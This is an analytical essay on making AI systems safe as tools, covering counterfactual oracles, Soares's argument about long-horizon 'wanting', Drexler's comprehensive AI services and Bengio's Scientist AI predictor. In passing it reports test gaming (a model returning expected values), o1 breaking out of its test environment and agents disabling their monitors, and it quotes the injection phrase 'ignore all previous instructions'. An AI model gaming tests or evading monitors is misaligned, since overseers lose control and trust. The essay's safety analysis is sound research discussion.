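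Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed a remedy, the counterfactual oracle, in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). According to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), a separate mechanism occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and the designers use those occasions to make the oracle predict what would happen if nobody read the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this works because the real world no longer affects the oracle's reward, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the world.

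Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes a world where nobody reads it, which is not the world its reader is in. Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence events and tries to stop the oracle from choosing between several self-fulfilling answers. The oracle instead reports a set of probabilities determined by a fixed mathematical rule. If the chance of a bank run without any forecast were 30%, the simplest version would, under a mild assumption about how readers react, give a range from 10% to 30%. This range omits the self-fulfilling answer of 90%, so Heitzig also offers a wider version that includes every such answer.

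*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between predictors, so that none benefits from making an event easier to predict. LawZero proposes keeping the effects of a predictor's answers out of its training entirely. Armstrong and O'Rorke recommend a more modest precaution, which is to choose questions whose answers don't depend on anyone knowing them. This would allow questions about tides but exclude questions about bank runs.

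### Whether long tasks bring wanting with them

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that capable AI without goals is nearly a contradiction. He uses "wanting" only to describe behaviour, so a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. People might reasonably start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

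Long projects run into surprises, so a system can finish them reliably only if it keeps returning to the same target after each surprise. By Soares's definition, such a system wants something. He admits that this part of the argument is almost a tautology.

The argument for danger depends on two further claims. The first is that the system's target may differ from the one its developers intended, much as evolution favoured people who had many children, but people then invented birth control. The second is that a system skilled at getting past obstacles may treat an attempt to shut it down as another. Neither claim follows from the definition, so both need evidence.

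When Soares wrote this, language models were poor at long tasks and showed little wanting of this kind. They have since become better at long tasks and begun to show more of this wanting, and the two changes came together, as he expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It*, collects early cases. OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem. The second case fits the claim about unintended targets, since the model tried to pass the tests rather than write working code. The OpenAI agents that disabled their monitors in 2026 fit the claim about obstacles, unless carelessness explains what they did. None of these cases shows a model still pursuing a goal after its task ended.

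A later review of Soares's post suggests three ways to avoid the problem he describes. A system might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to abandon the task when the two conflict. Its drive to finish the task might not lead it to resist people. Or developers could keep people involved and never build systems that complete long tasks alone. The third is Karnofsky's proposal, and Soares's argument does not refute it. A planner can suggest a way around each obstacle when asked, but the persistence comes from the person who keeps asking, which takes up that person's time.

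### Which objections apply to which systems

| Objection | Protein-structure predictor | General planner | Today's language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or misleading plans | Hardly applies | Applies fully | Applies in part, mainly through training on ratings |
| Plans that give the system more power | Doesn't apply | Applies fully | Applies, but people usually do this unprompted |
| Self-fulfilling forecasts | Doesn't apply | Applies | Weak in pretraining, stronger if developers train on the effects of answers |
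| Wanting | Doesn't apply | Applies if it also carries out its plans | Applies to models trained on long tasks and run as agents |

The protein predictor avoids the third problem because a protein doesn't react to a prediction of its shape. Narrowness alone doesn't explain this, since a bank-run forecaster is just as narrow and has the problem in full. The general planner is the hardest case. In his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler proposes to avoid building one by dividing the work among bounded services.

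Language models only partly fit Karnofsky's picture of tool AI. The scaffold usually carries out the actions, so an operator can remove that step, as he hoped. But the model contains no separate list of scored plans for a programmer to display. It produces the plan and the explanation as one piece of text, and developers have trained it partly on how people rate such text. It is therefore hard to be sure that the answer's likely effect on the reader did not influence what the model wrote.

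### What a passive tool leaves in place

Even if someone solved all of this and built a planner that answers truthfully, has no goals and never acts, people could still misuse it. Bostrom made this point about oracles that work exactly as intended. A secret police chief, for example, could ask the planner which residents are likely to organise the next protest and get an accurate answer. *From Superinelligence*, a reader's notes on Bostrom's book, records his assessment that an oracle would give its operator great power, perhaps enough for a decisive advantage over everyone else, and would offer limited protection against foolish use.

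One variation in the notes is an oracle that refuses to answer when it predicts disastrous consequences. This would stop some misuse, but the oracle would have to predict the effects of its own answers, which the counterfactual design was meant to avoid. A separate filter that blocks certain subjects would not require these predictions, but it would miss a harmful plan split into innocent-looking questions.

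Neither measure restrains the owner, who can switch off the refusals or keep an unfiltered copy. Bostrom doubts the obvious ranking of the four types partly because of this dependence on a single person. A perfectly obedient tool would help a tyrant, whom a sovereign with well-chosen goals could refuse. This is a poor reason to build a sovereign, since nobody knows how to guarantee its goals, but it means that even a safe tool needs rules about who may use it and who can check what they ask.

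## Comprehensive AI services

Eric Drexler's idea of dividing a general planner's work among bounded services is part of a larger argument about where AI ability comes from. He developed it between 2016 and 2018, when much of the writing on AI risk imagined a single machine that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself to become more intelligent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) looks instead at how people actually produce AI, and concludes that a large collection of services could do everything useful that such a machine could. Drexler calls this model comprehensive AI services, or CAIS.

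### How services add up to general ability

Drexler assumes that AI will gradually become able to do any task that people do. That includes the tasks of AI research and development, such as designing a network, choosing training settings and building tests. AI will therefore take over these tasks a few at a time, and automating each one will speed up work on the rest.

In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good called this kind of feedback an "intelligence explosion", and later writers usually pictured it happening inside one machine. In Drexler's version, the technology as a whole improves. If one program finds a better training method, developers can use it to build the next version of many other programs, and no program has to modify itself or have the goal of becoming smarter. This process might produce a self-improving agent, but it can run without one.

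Some of this automation was already happening. In a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) recalled a senior person at DeepMind telling him that choosing training settings, a laborious part of the work, would require human judgement. DeepMind researchers then published a method that chose them better than people did.

Some services build other services, so when someone has a task that no existing service covers, they can have a new one made for it. A collection of services that can keep doing this is generally intelligent, even if each service does only one job.

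Drexler also separates learning from competence. People tend to conflate the two because they go together in humans, but an expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems. In software, the two are normally separate. A maker of self-driving cars, for example, can pool data from its fleet, train a new version centrally, test it and then release it. The version on the road doesn't have to learn anything, so the test results are a better guide to how it will behave.

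### What makes a task bounded

Drexler's services "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His favourite example is translation, where the service takes in text, outputs a translation, and stops. A very good translator might need to know a lot about chemistry, history and human motives, but it would use that knowledge only to translate.

Drexler's argument relies on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. People usually cite the thesis to warn that a highly intelligent machine could have a terrible goal, but Drexler points out that its goal could equally well be small. Staying switched on and gathering resources mainly help with long-term goals. They are wasted effort for a task that ends in a minute, and training that rewards speed and efficiency should tend to remove these behaviors.

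In a summary of the report with the same title, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) notes that a service may still adopt such a subgoal if it is useful before the task ends. This exception is important because the OpenAI agents that disabled their monitors in 2026 were doing limited coding jobs, so limiting the task was not enough to keep them supervised.

Designing and testing a drug shows how one large job can become several bounded ones. The table gives one possible division, with invented limits.

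| Service | Input | Objective | Limit | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target finder | Published studies and genetic data | Name proteins that drive the disease | 20 proteins | A laboratory blocks each protein in diseased cells |
| Molecule designer | The shape of one protein | Propose molecules that bind to it | 200 molecules, two days of computing | A laboratory measures the binding |
| Toxicity predictor | One molecule | Estimate the chance of liver damage accurately | One estimate per molecule | Developers test it on drugs with known side effects |
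| Trial designer | The best molecule and all results so far | Plan a trial that could detect a useful benefit | One written plan | Statisticians and an ethics committee review it |
| Critic | The complete file | Find faults that hold up | 50 objections | Scientists investigate each one |

None of these services has the objective of getting the drug approved. An agent with that objective could gain by hiding a side effect from the regulator. The toxicity predictor gains nothing by hiding it, the critic does better by finding it, and the molecule designer never interacts with the regulator.

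Drexler gives several reasons why a collection of AI services need not behave as one agent, even if each service is rational. The services can compete, and a user who distrusts one can consult its rival. Game theory has many examples of rational players who together produce an outcome that none of them would have chosen. Drexler also argues that developers can prevent services from colluding, for example by using fixed programs, which cannot negotiate or adapt to one another's purposes.

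A drawback of dividing the work among services is that a person or another AI service has to carry results from one service to the next, decide whether 200 molecules are enough, and notice when two services rely on conflicting assumptions.

### What Drexler claims about agents

In his talk, Drexler said that many services are themselves agents, including self-driving cars, which have to plan and make decisions. He objects to the idea that advanced AI must take the form of one agent with broad, open-ended goals. He calls agents optional, and argues that a self-transforming agent would add little to what services already provided. He also expects powerful services to arrive first, so people could use them to defend against any dangerous agent that came later.

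Drexler acknowledges that AI services carry their own risks. People could combine them into a dangerous agent or use them to do harm, and competition could produce agent-like behaviour that nobody planned. He worries more about how people will use AI than about AI's own choices.

He does not expect leaders to hand over their most important decisions to AI. In markets and battles, speed can force people to give AI control of tactics. Strategy moves more slowly, the stakes are higher, and people have time to evaluate advice. In the talk, he imagined a military commander asking for several plans that balance the effect on the enemy, civilian deaths and international opinion differently, and then choosing one.

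### Whether one integrated system would do better

Shah agreed that services would probably come first, but expected integrated systems to replace them. He based this on the history of deep learning. In computer vision and language processing, networks trained on a whole task, from raw input to final output, had overtaken systems that people had divided into stages.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, explains why this might continue in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argues that people aren't clever enough to know how best to divide up complex thinking, so training will find better divisions than they can. For example, while writing the essay he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote the prose. Many tasks also draw on the same abilities,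 so it may be more efficient to build one system that has them all.

Ngo's overall objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. The molecule designer in the table, for example, is fairly safe because it has no information about clinical trials, but a designer with information about why earlier drugs had failed in trials would probably propose better molecules.

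Drexler answered Shah by email, and Shah published parts of the exchange. Drexler thinks an integrated agent looks simpler only because its mechanism is hidden. A system that can do both chemistry and statistics needs both abilities, wherever anyone draws its boundary. This is a good answer to the claim that integration is simpler, but it doesn't address Ngo's claim that training finds better divisions than people do.

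The exchange also narrowed the disagreement. Shah still expected integrated, opaque systems to win eventually, but he thought it reasonable to predict that they would specialise in bounded tasks and not search broadly for long-term plans. He worried, however, that training might give them goals by accident. If he is right, people would no longer be able to read what passes between the parts, but they would not necessarily get the single scheming machine that Drexler was arguing against. One commenter suggested an intermediate design, in which separate services are trained together so that each adapts to the others. Shah replied that their shared representations would then be harder for people to interpret.

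### Whether a chain of services becomes an agent

Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's summary, asked why someone couldn't connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and connect both to the internet. As in Armstrong's example about preventing suffering, a planner asked to cure cancer might return a plan that causes human extinction. The planner would have finished its bounded task, but the plan would contain all the dangerous subgoals.

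Shah replied that this pair would still differ from an agent with a built-in goal, because people could read the plan before it ran, compare it with a model of what humans approve of, and change the request. But in Dai's scenario, a builder in a hurry removes the part that makes plans readable and sends them straight to the machine. Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, thought Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a request, and would want people to break it down and only senior decision-makers to have access to the strongest planners. McCluskey added that this depends on responsible organisations developing powerful services well before anyone else, which he considered plausible but one of the weakest parts of the analysis.

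The answer to Dai's question is now fairly clear. A scaffold is a connection of this kind, and scaffolds were easy to make once language models were good enough.

Ngo describes two other ways services could become something like an agent. First, combining services for new tasks requires an overseer that understands the world broadly and can follow a plan for as long as it takes. If this overseer has goals, it can use all the other services to pursue them. Second, companies may replace people with AI to save time and money. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, the company has little reason to keep the executive and may end up with an AI system told to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

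Drexler's point that strategy is slow only partly answers the objection. Leaders may well want to keep their authority, but they keep very little of it if they approve whatever the system recommends.

### Drexler's revisions

Drexler published the report about a month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, an early language model that could write passable prose. In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, he went back through the report section by section. He thought his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although the technology had turned out very differently from anything he had anticipated.

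Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt one model to many roles with prompts or extra training. He also conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a unified agent would be more complex to build. He now thought that general agents might be easier to develop than he had expected and that people were likely to develop them, but he still saw no persuasive argument that they were worth more than a set of task-focused agents.

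*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) treats the report's omission of language models as a more serious gap. Its author understood the report to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. Readers discussing the paper disagreed about whether GPT-4 was one system or many. One side pointed out that all its copies had the same memories and received the same upgrades, and that three big laboratories with three big models hardly resembled a varied economy of services. The other side answered that GPT-4 was still a bounded service, since its copies didn't coordinate to pursue long-term goals. The two sides were partly addressing different questions. Drexler was wrong about what the services would be made of, but in 2023 he was still largely right about how they behaved.

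Drexler still argues against putting agents at the centre of thinking about AI. In January 2026, Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, credited him with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as many interacting services rather than as one independent agent. A summary of *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a guide to his recent work, lists questions he leaves underexplored, including when agents might still be desirable.

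### The Fermat proof as a test

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995, written for experts. Translating such a proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, is an enormous job. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude did it in 11 days, writing 13 million lines and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

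*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how dozens of agents shared the work under one researcher. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The team then moved to Prove2Me, a platform that maps each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. An agent could look up which statements were ready, prove one, and save it in a separate file that the computer could check independently.

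This is close to what Drexler described. The job had a definite end, its parts had clear boundaries, and a separate program checked the results. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a multi-year project to formalise the theorem, writes in *FLT* (2026) on his blog Xena that he also compiled the code and ran an independent checker on it, and that the code passed.

But the workers were agents, and all of them ran the same general model. This doesn't contradict Drexler, who allows for agents that do bounded tasks. It does support Ngo's complaint that the word "service" is too vague to be much use for more powerful AI, since it covers both a translation program and dozens of agents working for 11 days.

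Anthropic then repeated the job without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work, using 1,000 agents running an early version of a newer model. The agents received 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the approach and some general tools, including a shared database. One agent led and the other 999 helped. They finished in 28.7 hours, generated a third as much output as the earlier run, and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

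The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the second team started with 47 lemmas proved in the first run. Even so, the result supports Shah and Ngo. A structure people designed for the job was essential in September, but by November a stronger model worked without it. The lead agent also had roughly the role of Ngo's overseer, since it was there to divide up the problem and assign the parts.

The bounds came mostly from outside the agents. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment without internet access. A classifier examined every command before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. Lean would also reject a false proof, however persuasive the agents' notes were. Few jobs have a check this good. No program can certify that a drug is safe, for example, and trials that provide even partial evidence of safety take years. Buzzard adds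 that the formalisation faithfully follows the early literature and contributes essentially nothing new to mathematics, so it tests how well agents can organise a huge known task but provides little evidence about their ability to do open-ended research.

### Which predictions held

| Drexler's expectation | Result by late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research piece by piece and speeds it up | Held | The AI Futures Project estimates that AI speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7 |
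| Progress doesn't depend on an agent that rewrites itself | Held so far | Developers still train each new model, though agents do much of the work |
| Systems don't have to learn while they work | Mostly held | Weights normally stay fixed, but scaffolds carry notes from one session to the next |
| Specialised systems provide most services | Failed | One general model fills many roles |
| There is little demand for unified AI that carries out large tasks by itself | Failed | Companies sell general agents that work for days or take on ongoing responsibilities |
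| People keep the strategic decisions | Unclear | Researchers chose the goal in both Fermat runs, which reveals little about companies or armies |
| Failures become familiar while they are still small | Held so far | Developers disclosed many minor incidents in 2026 |

The failed prediction about demand weakens Drexler's case the most. He hoped that safe practice would largely match ordinary commercial practice, so that developers could follow the services model without slowing down. If customers want general agents, someone has to impose the bounds deliberately, by giving each job an end point, a budget, limited access and an independent check. Anthropic did this for 1,000 agents working on a theorem. It would be much harder for a personal assistant, because users want it to run indefinitely and it needs access to their email and bank accounts.

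## Scientist AI: a predictor trained to have no stake in outcomes

Drexler wanted to limit AI systems by giving them bounded jobs. Yoshua Bengio's proposal, Scientist AI, limits them through training instead. Its core is a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true, and developers never adjust it based on the effects of its answers.

The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues suggested that scientists could use the system as a research tool, operators could have it check what AI agents are about to do, and AI researchers could use it to design superintelligent systems more safely. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) states the core of the proposal mathematically and argues that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

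### Recording who said what

A language model learns to continue text, whether the text is true, mistaken or manipulative. People write to persuade, sell or entertain, so the model also learns how people pursue goals through language. Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore change the data before training starts, a step they call contextualisation. For example, they would replace the false statement "The Sun revolves around the Earth" with the true statement that Ptolemy wrote it.

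Software would sort everything into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, proven mathematics and the output of computer code count as facts. Anything else becomes a communication act, which records who said something, where and when. For example, "Hello!" becomes the fact that somebody said hello. Attackers often hijack chatbots by hiding a command such as "ignore all previous instructions" in a document. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* suggests that this trick would probably not work on the system, which would read the command only as something that somebody wrote.

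The predictor still has to work out which claims are true. Whenever the data contain a claim, the design requires the truth of that claim to be one of the possible explanations for why somebody made it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new compound has a 10% chance of lowering blood pressure before anyone has reported on it. Its manufacturer then announces that it works. If manufacturers make this announcement for 90% of compounds that work and 60% of those that don't, the chance rises only to

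0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

A trial then measures a fall in blood pressure, which happens with 80% of compounds that work and 5% of those that don't. That raises the chance that the compound works to about 73%. If ten newspapers had repeated the announcement, the figure would hardly change, because they would probably have repeated it whether or not the compound worked. But a model trained to continue text becomes more likely to state that the compound works each time another newspaper repeats the announcement.

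Outside science and mathematics, nearly all records would be communication acts. Bengio and colleagues still expect facts to emerge from them, because one fact can explain why many people in different places say similar things. They treat this as a premise that needs testing. A popular myth can also explain why many people say the same thing, so the method probably works best where some independent measurements can help distinguish facts from myths.

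The bigger gap is that nobody has specified how to separate facts from claims. Bengio and colleagues list requirements that the software must meet but give no algorithm. A table in a medical journal, for instance, could count as a set of measurements or as a claim by its authors to have made them. The instruction to treat doubtful cases as claims is sensible, but each case treated this way leaves the predictor with fewer facts to learn from.

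### Training toward the posterior

The 73% in the example is a posterior, the probability that results from combining a starting assumption, called a prior, with the evidence. Bengio and colleagues propose a prior that covers every possible causal explanation of the data and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Nobody can calculate the resulting posterior exactly, so a neural network has to approximate it.

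The network starts with random weights, not those of an existing language model, because the safety argument covers only predictors trained on contextualised data. Its training score measures how far its answers are from the posterior, and reaches zero only if every answer matches. The finished predictor takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In LawZero's example, it returns 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

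Bengio and colleagues call such answers honest, meaning that the answers depend only on the prior, the data and the available computing power. An honest answer can still be wrong. If two theories fit all the data equally well, the predictor averages them, and Fornasiere and colleagues point out that it has no drive to run an experiment that would decide between them. An agent rewarded for being right about the world might have a reason to run one.

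The 2025 paper claims that this kind of system becomes safer with more computing power, because training has a single best solution and more computing power brings the predictor closer to it. That is plausible for approximation errors. But more computing power doesn't help when the data are too thin to reveal a danger, because the best solution then misses the danger too.

### The generator and the guardrail

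A predictor that only returns probabilities can't come up with ideas, so a second network, the generator, proposes hypotheses, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. If someone asks whether a mathematical conjecture is true, the generator might sketch several proofs. The predictor would evaluate the steps, and the system would average over the sketches. Users could also read the sketches as an explanation of the answer.

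Fornasiere and colleagues allow the generator to produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, as long as a neutral predictor evaluates them. With a perfect predictor this would be fine, because averaging correctly over any set of hypotheses gives the same answer. But a real predictor will judge some hypotheses better than others. A generator that kept proposing hypotheses the predictor misjudges in the same direction could shift the result, so the generator probably needs some scrutiny too.

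The last component is a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates the chance that releasing it will lead to a harm the designers have specified, and compares this with the chance if the system withholds the answer. In one of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this number would cause harm. The system therefore returns a symbol meaning "no prediction".

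The formal rule compares the odds of harm with and without an answer. If the chance of harm were 1% without the answer and about 30% with it, releasing the answer would multiply the odds by about 42. This comparison assumes that silence is safe, which may be false when someone asks whether two medicines are dangerous together. Small increases can also accumulate. If 100 separate answers each raised the odds of the same harm by 5%, and these increases multiplied, the odds would be about 131 times higher. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to whoever builds a concrete system to show that the total risk stays acceptable.

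### What consequence-invariant training rules out

In consequence-invariant training, the effects of a system's deployed outputs never influence how the system is updated. The rule covers the training score, the method for adjusting the weights and the choice between saved versions of the network. It also excludes rewards based on predicted effects, so developers can't get around it by simulating the consequences.

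| Training practice | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring answers against a fixed set of records | Yes | The answers can't change the records |
| Rewarding answers that users approve of | No | It selects answers for their effect on people |
| Rewarding a system for completing a task in the world | No | It selects outputs for what they bring about |
| Keeping the saved version whose forecasts did best after release | No | A version could do well by making its forecasts come true |
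| Training the predictor to answer "what would happen if we did this?" | Yes | It learns about consequences without any reward for causing them |
| Adding last year's events to the data for a new predictor | Yes | They enter as ordinary records in a separate training run |

The second and third rows exclude most of what companies now do to a language model after pretraining. The fourth may be the hardest to obey for long. If LawZero released a new predictor every year and dropped the designs that customers complained about, no single training run would break the rule, but after ten years the customers' reactions would have shaped the product. Bengio and colleagues forbid using the outcomes of deployment to choose which future predictors to keep. A non-profit can perhaps follow this rule, but a company that needs to sell the product would find it difficult.

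The paper also gives a stricter, mathematical version of the rule. This version involves swapping possible futures that are equally likely under the prior, while leaving the past unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor the same way before and after the swap.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The predictor forecasts the chance of a move up, and any forecast between 25% and 75% is self-fulfilling, so the predictor could in principle steer the number. Up and down are mirror images here, so a predictor that satisfies the rule and forecasts 70% at −3 must forecast 30% at +3. It can't drive the number to +5 from every starting point, because it would have to forecast more than 50% at both −3 and +3. It can drive the number to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

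Few real outcomes have such a neat mirror image. For example, there is no obvious way to swap a country's two political parties and leave everything else equally likely. Bengio and colleagues say the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, but they don't analyse how many there would be in practice. They also accept that the strict rule is hard to verify from a system's answers. The informal rule is much easier to check, because an auditor can read the training code and see whether anything that happens after release feeds back into training.

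### Asking about answers the predictor might give

Consequence-invariant training removes the reward for steering outcomes, but a forecast of a bank run can still cause one. The 2025 paper suggested having the AI predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. Heitzig's objection to counterfactual oracles applies here, since the person reading the forecast lives in a world where the AI exists and has influence.

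The later papers use a different kind of counterfactual question, one that specifies the published forecast, such as "If the system were to publish 30%, what would be the chance of a run?" Because the question fixes the published number, the predictor can't change it by answering differently, so shading the answer gains nothing.

In the earlier bank example, the correct answer to that question is 24.6%, so 30% would be a bad forecast to publish. The surrounding software asks the same question about other numbers, finds the three forecasts that would stay accurate if published (10%, 60% and 90%), and then has to pick one. Bengio and colleagues require it to follow explicit rules that people can audit, and suggest preferring the forecast with the least predicted harm, which would be 10%. Fornasiere and colleagues instead mention picking the forecast that commits the least about the future.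 On the most natural reading, that is 60%, because it is the closest to even odds, but a run would be six times as likely if the software published 60% as it would be if it published 10%.

Either way, the system influences whether the bank survives. The approach is an improvement because this influence comes from a written rule that a regulator could read and dispute, rather than from something encoded in the weights during training. It also needs accurate answers about forecasts that nobody has published, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, harmless situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

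### The safety theorem

All of this reduces the pressure toward hidden goals, but training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The central theorem limits the chance of that:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The designers choose a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight, and set a limit on how much the predictor may raise the odds of it. A predictor is "dangerous" if using it behind its guardrail raises those odds by more than the limit, compared with a system that never answers anything.

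The predictors that random starting weights could produce can be grouped by roughly how far their answers are from the posterior. R is the largest fraction of any group that is dangerous, and C is the most by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within any group. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could make them up to 1,000 times more common, the chance of ending up with one would be at most one in a million.

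The proof is short. If the dangerous fraction is at most C × R in every group, it is also at most C × R overall. The theorem assumes that a finite C exists, but a finite C can still be too large for the limit to be useful. If R is one in a billion and C is a billion, the limit is 100%. Whether the result is reassuring therefore depends on the reasons for thinking that C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be calculated directly in practice.

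The wider safety argument rests on these conditions:

- The harm requires many coordinated errors, which makes dangerous predictors rare to begin with (a small R).
- Training has no signal that points toward dangerous predictors, and any accidental link between danger and a good training score is weak (a small C).
- Nobody has built the prior or chosen the data in order to steer events.
- A predictor that matched the posterior exactly would be safe behind its guardrail.

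Readers who doubt the second condition can use a simpler result. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so it is safe behind the guardrail if the posterior is. But this holds only in the limit, which real training never reaches. The theorem is meant to cover the imperfect predictors that developers would actually have.

### When errors share a cause

The case for a small R is that serious harm takes many separate mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To do severe damage to 100 healthy people, the chatbot might need 100 harmful replies to each of them, and the predictor would have to pass all 10,000 as safe. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

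A smaller toy example shows how much depends on independence. Suppose a harm needs 20 wrong answers, each with a probability of 0.1.

| | Chance of all 20 errors | After training makes it 10 times more common |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 errors are independent | 0.1²⁰ = 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Shared causes leave only two independent errors | 0.1² = 10⁻² | 10⁻¹, or 10% |

Errors in different answers probably share causes, because a neural network uses the same weights for every question. This lets it answer questions that were not in its training data, but it also means that one misconception can affect thousands of answers. A predictor that underestimates the harm done by flattery could approve 10,000 of the chatbot's replies because of that one error.

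Bengio and colleagues partly address this problem by arguing that a misconception that broad should make many answers worse and so raise the training score, which training would tend to correct. They also require a minimum share of training to concern the questions the guardrail will use. This works if the misconception substantially raises the training score. In an appendix, they acknowledge that their estimate of rarity can break down if the harmful errors lie in directions that hardly affect that score. Mathematics alone can't settle whether this happens in real networks.

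Experiments could provide evidence against the theorem's premises. Researchers could train many predictors, group them by score and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that R isn't small, but finding none would prove much less, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Another difficulty is that R concerns networks with random weights, almost all of which are useless at prediction. The groups that matter most contain networks that are accurate by luck, and these are too rare to collect by generating random networks.

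### What the argument leaves out

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It addresses one danger, that the predictor itself develops hidden goals.

The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes. It measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, so a hazard that the data don't reveal doesn't count. Suppose a user asks about a chemical that nobody has recognised as poisonous. The predictor could match the posterior perfectly, release the answer and contribute to a death without being "dangerous" in the theorem's sense.

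The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse either. LawZero describes a predictor that can estimate whether an action violates a moral principle but has no concern for the principle, so it would help a poisoner as readily as a doctor unless someone had set the guardrail to prevent it. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that access will need restrictions. For the public, they think it may be enough to allow only factual questions and forbid questions about how agents would behave, since someone could otherwise ask what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. If applied strictly, the second restriction would rule out most questions in economics, politics and business, because they are about how people will behave.

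A network might also give honest-looking explanations while something else in its weights determines the answers that matter. Researchers call the general problem eliciting latent knowledge. Scientist AI makes this concealment harder because the hypotheses that support an answer are written in ordinary language and the predictor has to assign them consistent probabilities. Bengio and colleagues say this solves only part of the problem, since a network may represent things it can't put into words.

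People can build an agent out of a predictor. A short program could draft ten sales emails, use the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to produce a sale, send the best and repeat. The predictor would still have no goal, but the program would make the combined system pursue sales. Bengio and colleagues allow for such systems and prefer them to current agents because the goal is in code that people can inspect. This helps when the operator is responsible, but it doesn't protect against an operator who writes a bad goal and removes the guardrail, which anyone could do if the weights were public. LawZero is still working on the separate problem of making agents built on the predictor safe.

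### Whether it would be capable enough

Bengio and colleagues argue that a good predictor would lose nothing essential compared with a language model. Contextualisation adds information about sources without removing any text, so someone could in principle recover ordinary next-word predictions by asking the right questions. They present this as an engineering requirement and say they haven't verified it in practice, and the paper reports no results from a trained predictor.

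Even if correct, the claim only compares the predictor with a pretrained language model. Companies add much of an agent's skill after pretraining, through reinforcement learning, and Scientist AI can't acquire skill in the same way. Developers couldn't let the predictor attempt a 50-step software repair and reward it when the program works. They could give it records of other systems' repairs, let the surrounding software run code and return the results as evidence, and train the part that selects such tools to choose those that make the predictor more accurate. The paper doesn't show how much of the gap this would close. LawZero's claim of "no trade-off between accuracy and safety" is therefore about the accuracy of predictions, and doesn't establish that the system could do an agent's work equally well.

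One of LawZero's experiments, described on its *Research* page, tested open-weight models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families with 8 to 32 billion parameters. While a model processed a particular sentence, the researchers either switched off some of its activations or added random noise to them, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could identify the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. After seeing some labelled examples, they could also learn to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart. Developers sometimes switch off activations during training, so a model might be able to detect that it is in training and behave differently. This is a reason to worry about existing models, but the experiment did not test Scientist AI.

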